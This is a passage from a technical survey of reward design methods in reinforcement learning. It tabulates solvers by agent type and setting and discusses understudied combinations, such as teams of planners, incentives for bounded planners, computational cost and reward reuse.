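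*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) has a tidier scheme, which classifies rewards by whether they come from people or AI, whether they concern the task or the agent's own motivation, and whether the designer's feedback takes the form of demonstrations, goals or preferences. The scheme works well for rewards that express what people want, but it has no obvious place for a reward that LIRPG learns from the objective return, because neither a person nor a large pretrained model supplied that reward. It also doesn't separate learning from planning, or single-agent from multi-agent settings.

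### The methods by solver, agent and setting

Two methods in the table below need a short introduction. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) find the weights of a reward by asking a person to compare trajectories. Suppose the warehouse designer prefers 30 deliveries with one damaged parcel to 36 deliveries with four. Then the weights must satisfy $30w_1 + w_2 > 36w_1 + 4w_2$, so one damaged parcel must outweigh two deliveries. Each answer rules out some possible weights, much as each refused offer does in policy teaching. In Language to Rewards, a 2023 method described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model sets the weights of ready-made reward terms for a robot that plans its movements.

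A "model" in the table is something that predicts what the environment will do, whether the designer or the agent uses it. A simulator used only for training does not count. The last column shows which of the resources used to find a reward are counted in the experiments or proofs. "Experience" means that the agent learned its reward within the same number of steps as the methods it was compared with, but extra computation and tuning were not counted. A dash means that the method does not search for a reward.

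| Solver | Method | Agent | Setting | Model needed | Cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Potential-based shaping | Either | Single or team | No | – |
| Formula | Tiered rewards | Either | Single | No | – |
| Formula | Difference rewards | Learning | Team | Usually | – |
| Formula, tuned size | Variance bonus (Sorg) | Planning | Single | Yes, learned | No |
| Exhaustive search | Singh and colleagues; Fish-or-Bait | Learning | Single | No | No |
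| Exhaustive search | Corridor grids (Sorg) | Planning | Single | Yes, learned | No |
| Evolutionary search | Niekum and colleagues; GERS | Learning | Single | No | No |
| Evolutionary search | Grunitzki and colleagues | Learning | Team | No | No |
| Bayesian optimisation | Mguni and colleagues | Learning | Self-interested | Simulator of the agents | No |
| Gradient | PGRD (Sorg) | Planning | Single | Yes, often learned | Experience |
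| Gradient and others | Bratman and colleagues | Planning | Single | Yes | Computing time |
| Gradient | Atari bonuses (Guo and colleagues) | Planning | Single | Yes, the emulator | Use of the reward only |
| Gradient | LIRPG | Learning | Single | No | Experience |
| Gradient | Lifetime rewards (Zheng and colleagues) | Learning | Single | No | No |
| Gradient | BARFI; bilevel proofs | Learning | Single | No | Samples, in the proofs |
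| Gradient | Liu and colleagues | Planning | Team | Yes | Computing time |
| Gradient | LIIR | Learning | Team | No | Experience |
| Gradient | LIO | Learning | Self-interested | No | Experience |
| Gradient | PANDA | Learning | Self-interested | No | Samples, in the proof |
| Gradient | AMID | Equilibrium computed | Self-interested | Yes | No |
| Gradient | Wei and colleagues | Perfect planning | Self-interested | Yes | No |
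| Constrained optimisation | Sowerby and colleagues; Devidze | Learning | Single | Yes | No |
| Constrained optimisation | Banihashem and colleagues | Either, if near-optimal | Single | Yes | No |
| Constrained optimisation | Shi and Knox | Either | Single | No | Number of questions |
| Constrained optimisation | Zhang and Parkes | Perfect planning | Self-interested | Yes | Number of offers |
| Constrained optimisation | Ben-Porat and colleagues; Najib and Perelli | Perfect planning | Self-interested | Yes | No |
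| Language model | Eureka; R2E; RF-Agent (Gao and colleagues) | Learning | Single | No | No |
| Language model, trained | DERL (Cheng and colleagues) | Learning | Single | No | No |
| Language model | Language to Rewards | Planning | Single | Yes | – |
| Language model | Urgun and Gungor | Learning | Team | No | No |
| Inference | Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Planning | Single | Yes | No |

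### Borderline cases

Planners that learn their model are the hardest to classify. This report counts them as planning agents because they choose actions by planning. But the reward also determines where the agent goes, and so what model it learns, so the reward's full effect appears slowly, as in a learning agent. The changing model matters when applying a solver because the convergence proof for PGRD, for example, requires a fixed model.

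DERL has the computational demands of an evolutionary search, because its solver receives only the agents' scores. It could still be classed as a gradient method, since its language model learns by policy gradient. Cheng and colleagues describe this as capturing an empirical form of the gradient through the agent's training.

Some work changes the problem so that the designer need not start with an objective reward. In *RDA*'s (2026) definition, the designer supplies an instruction, such as a text or a video, and a score function measures how well the trained policy follows it. Shi and Knox also start without an objective reward, but their method produces a statement of what the designer wants. A designer with a weak agent might still need a guidance reward that differs from that statement.

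### Teams of planners since 2014

The rest of this section covers five combinations that appear to be little studied. Only the first had its own literature search, which may have missed relevant work that uses other terms or is hard to find. The evidence for the other four is weaker, since it is only that the methods in the table rarely or never cover them.

The search for work later than Liu and colleagues' on designed rewards in teams of planners found related papers, but none that optimised the reward. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) comes closest. It plans routes for a group of agents on a grid. The natural reward is the share of agents that reach their goals, but a tree search would rarely find any reward that way. The paper therefore adds a reward for each agent that depends on how often it reaches cells on its own shortest path. This is effectively a guidance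 reward, though the paper does not call it that, and it is chosen by hand. The planner also searches a single tree for the whole group, unlike a team in which each member plans for itself.

In *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding* (2023), each agent plans for itself by simulating joint moves with the agents near it. The search reuses the reward that was used to train a separate policy, which guides the search.

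*Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (2020) addresses coordination without changing the reward. If several cleaning robots each plan the best route as though alone, they may all head for the same littered area. In the paper's method, each robot learns to predict what its teammates will do.

This gap seems more likely to reflect neglect than a belief that better predictions make designed rewards unnecessary. Liu and colleagues found that learned rewards helped with all seven of the teammate models they tried, so better predictions do not obviously replace designed rewards. The method already exists and is not restricted to two agents, although noisy gradients could become a problem in larger teams.

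### Self-interested planners

The table has several rows for this combination, but the agents in all of them plan perfectly. The missing case is a designer who offers incentives to planners with limited search. Such planners may not respond to a payment that would change a perfect planner's behavior. In the two-move example of Ben-Porat and colleagues, the designer offers a bonus for the last move of a route. A follower that looks only one move ahead might not see the bonus when it chooses its first move. The closest work, by Yu and Ho, models a follower with bounded rationality, but it has only one follower.

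With perfect planners, the designer can predict the outcome from the equilibria of the game. But two UCT planners with 100 simulated runs each may settle on behavior that is not an equilibrium, and a different search depth could change that behavior.

In another version of the problem, there is no central designer, and each agent's owner chooses its guidance reward. Sorg avoided this in Othello by fixing the opponent, which turned the game into a single-agent problem. He expected optimal rewards for several agents to follow game-theoretic principles, but did not know whether PGRD would work if both players adjusted their rewards at once. Each solver would then estimate a gradient against an opponent that kept changing.

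### The full cost in deep reinforcement learning

In the table, only experiments with planners on fairly small problems count the computing time spent improving the reward. For deep learning agents, methods such as LIRPG come closest, because their comparisons count experience. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists computational efficiency as something it does not study.

Strong mitigation is easier to define for a planner, which has a fixed time for each decision. A deep learning agent uses experience, computation and tuning, and a method can save one while using more of another. For example, LaRes, a 2025 method in the same benchmark, trains a population of agents on different rewards but lets them share their experience, recalculating the reward of each stored step for every agent. This saves experience, but the designer still has to train every agent.

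A rough test would be simple, though. If a search trains 80 policies, the designer could also give an agent with the plain objective reward as much training as all 80 combined. This would roughly double the computation the experiment needs, so such tests seem to be missing from the table more because researchers neglected them than because they are difficult.

### One reward for several agents

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of reuse so far, and their learned rewards also helped Q-learners. Booth and colleagues found that which rewards worked best depended much more on the agent. Neither group tried moving a reward between a learner and a planner.

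Booth and colleagues do supply a useful definition. Let $D_1$ be the agents and environments on which a designer tuned a reward $r_1$, and $D$ a wider range of them. The reward is overfitted to $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

$$J_{D_1}(r_1) > J_{D_1}(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad J_D(r_1) < J_D(r_2)$$

where $J$ is the average objective return. A designer who wants a reusable reward should then maximise $J_D$. With a search like Eureka's, this means training each candidate on several algorithms, so four algorithms would cost about four times as much as one.

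Most designers probably see no need for this, because they have one agent and want it to work. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also suggest choosing the reward together with the rest of the agent, whereas automated systems usually settle the reward first. This could produce a better agent, but would probably make the reward even more specific to that agent. Reuse matters more when researchers publish a reward as part of a benchmark.

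### Solvers on the same task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closest to a direct comparison, but a language model writes the rewards in all six methods it compares. Its software also includes a simplified version of the exhaustive search by Singh and colleagues, but the comparison leaves it out. None of its 14 methods computes a gradient through the agent's learning. Bratman and colleagues compared a gradient solver with a bandit and Q-learning, but only for planners.

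The solvers are hard to compare partly because they search different sets of rewards, from programs to neural networks to short lists of weights. LIRPG also needs access to the agent's updates, while a search that trains an agent on each candidate reward and scores the result does not. A fair test could have a language model write the reward terms once, then let each solver choose the weights using the same total number of training steps.

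If the language model mostly adjusts weights in later rounds, as the benchmark's researchers suspect, an evolution strategy or a gradient might do that with less computation. R\*, one of the six methods, already divides the work in a similar way, with the language model writing the reward and a separate procedure refitting its numbers to comparisons between pieces of the agent's behaviour. The benchmark did not test this refitting step against other ways of choosing the same numbers.
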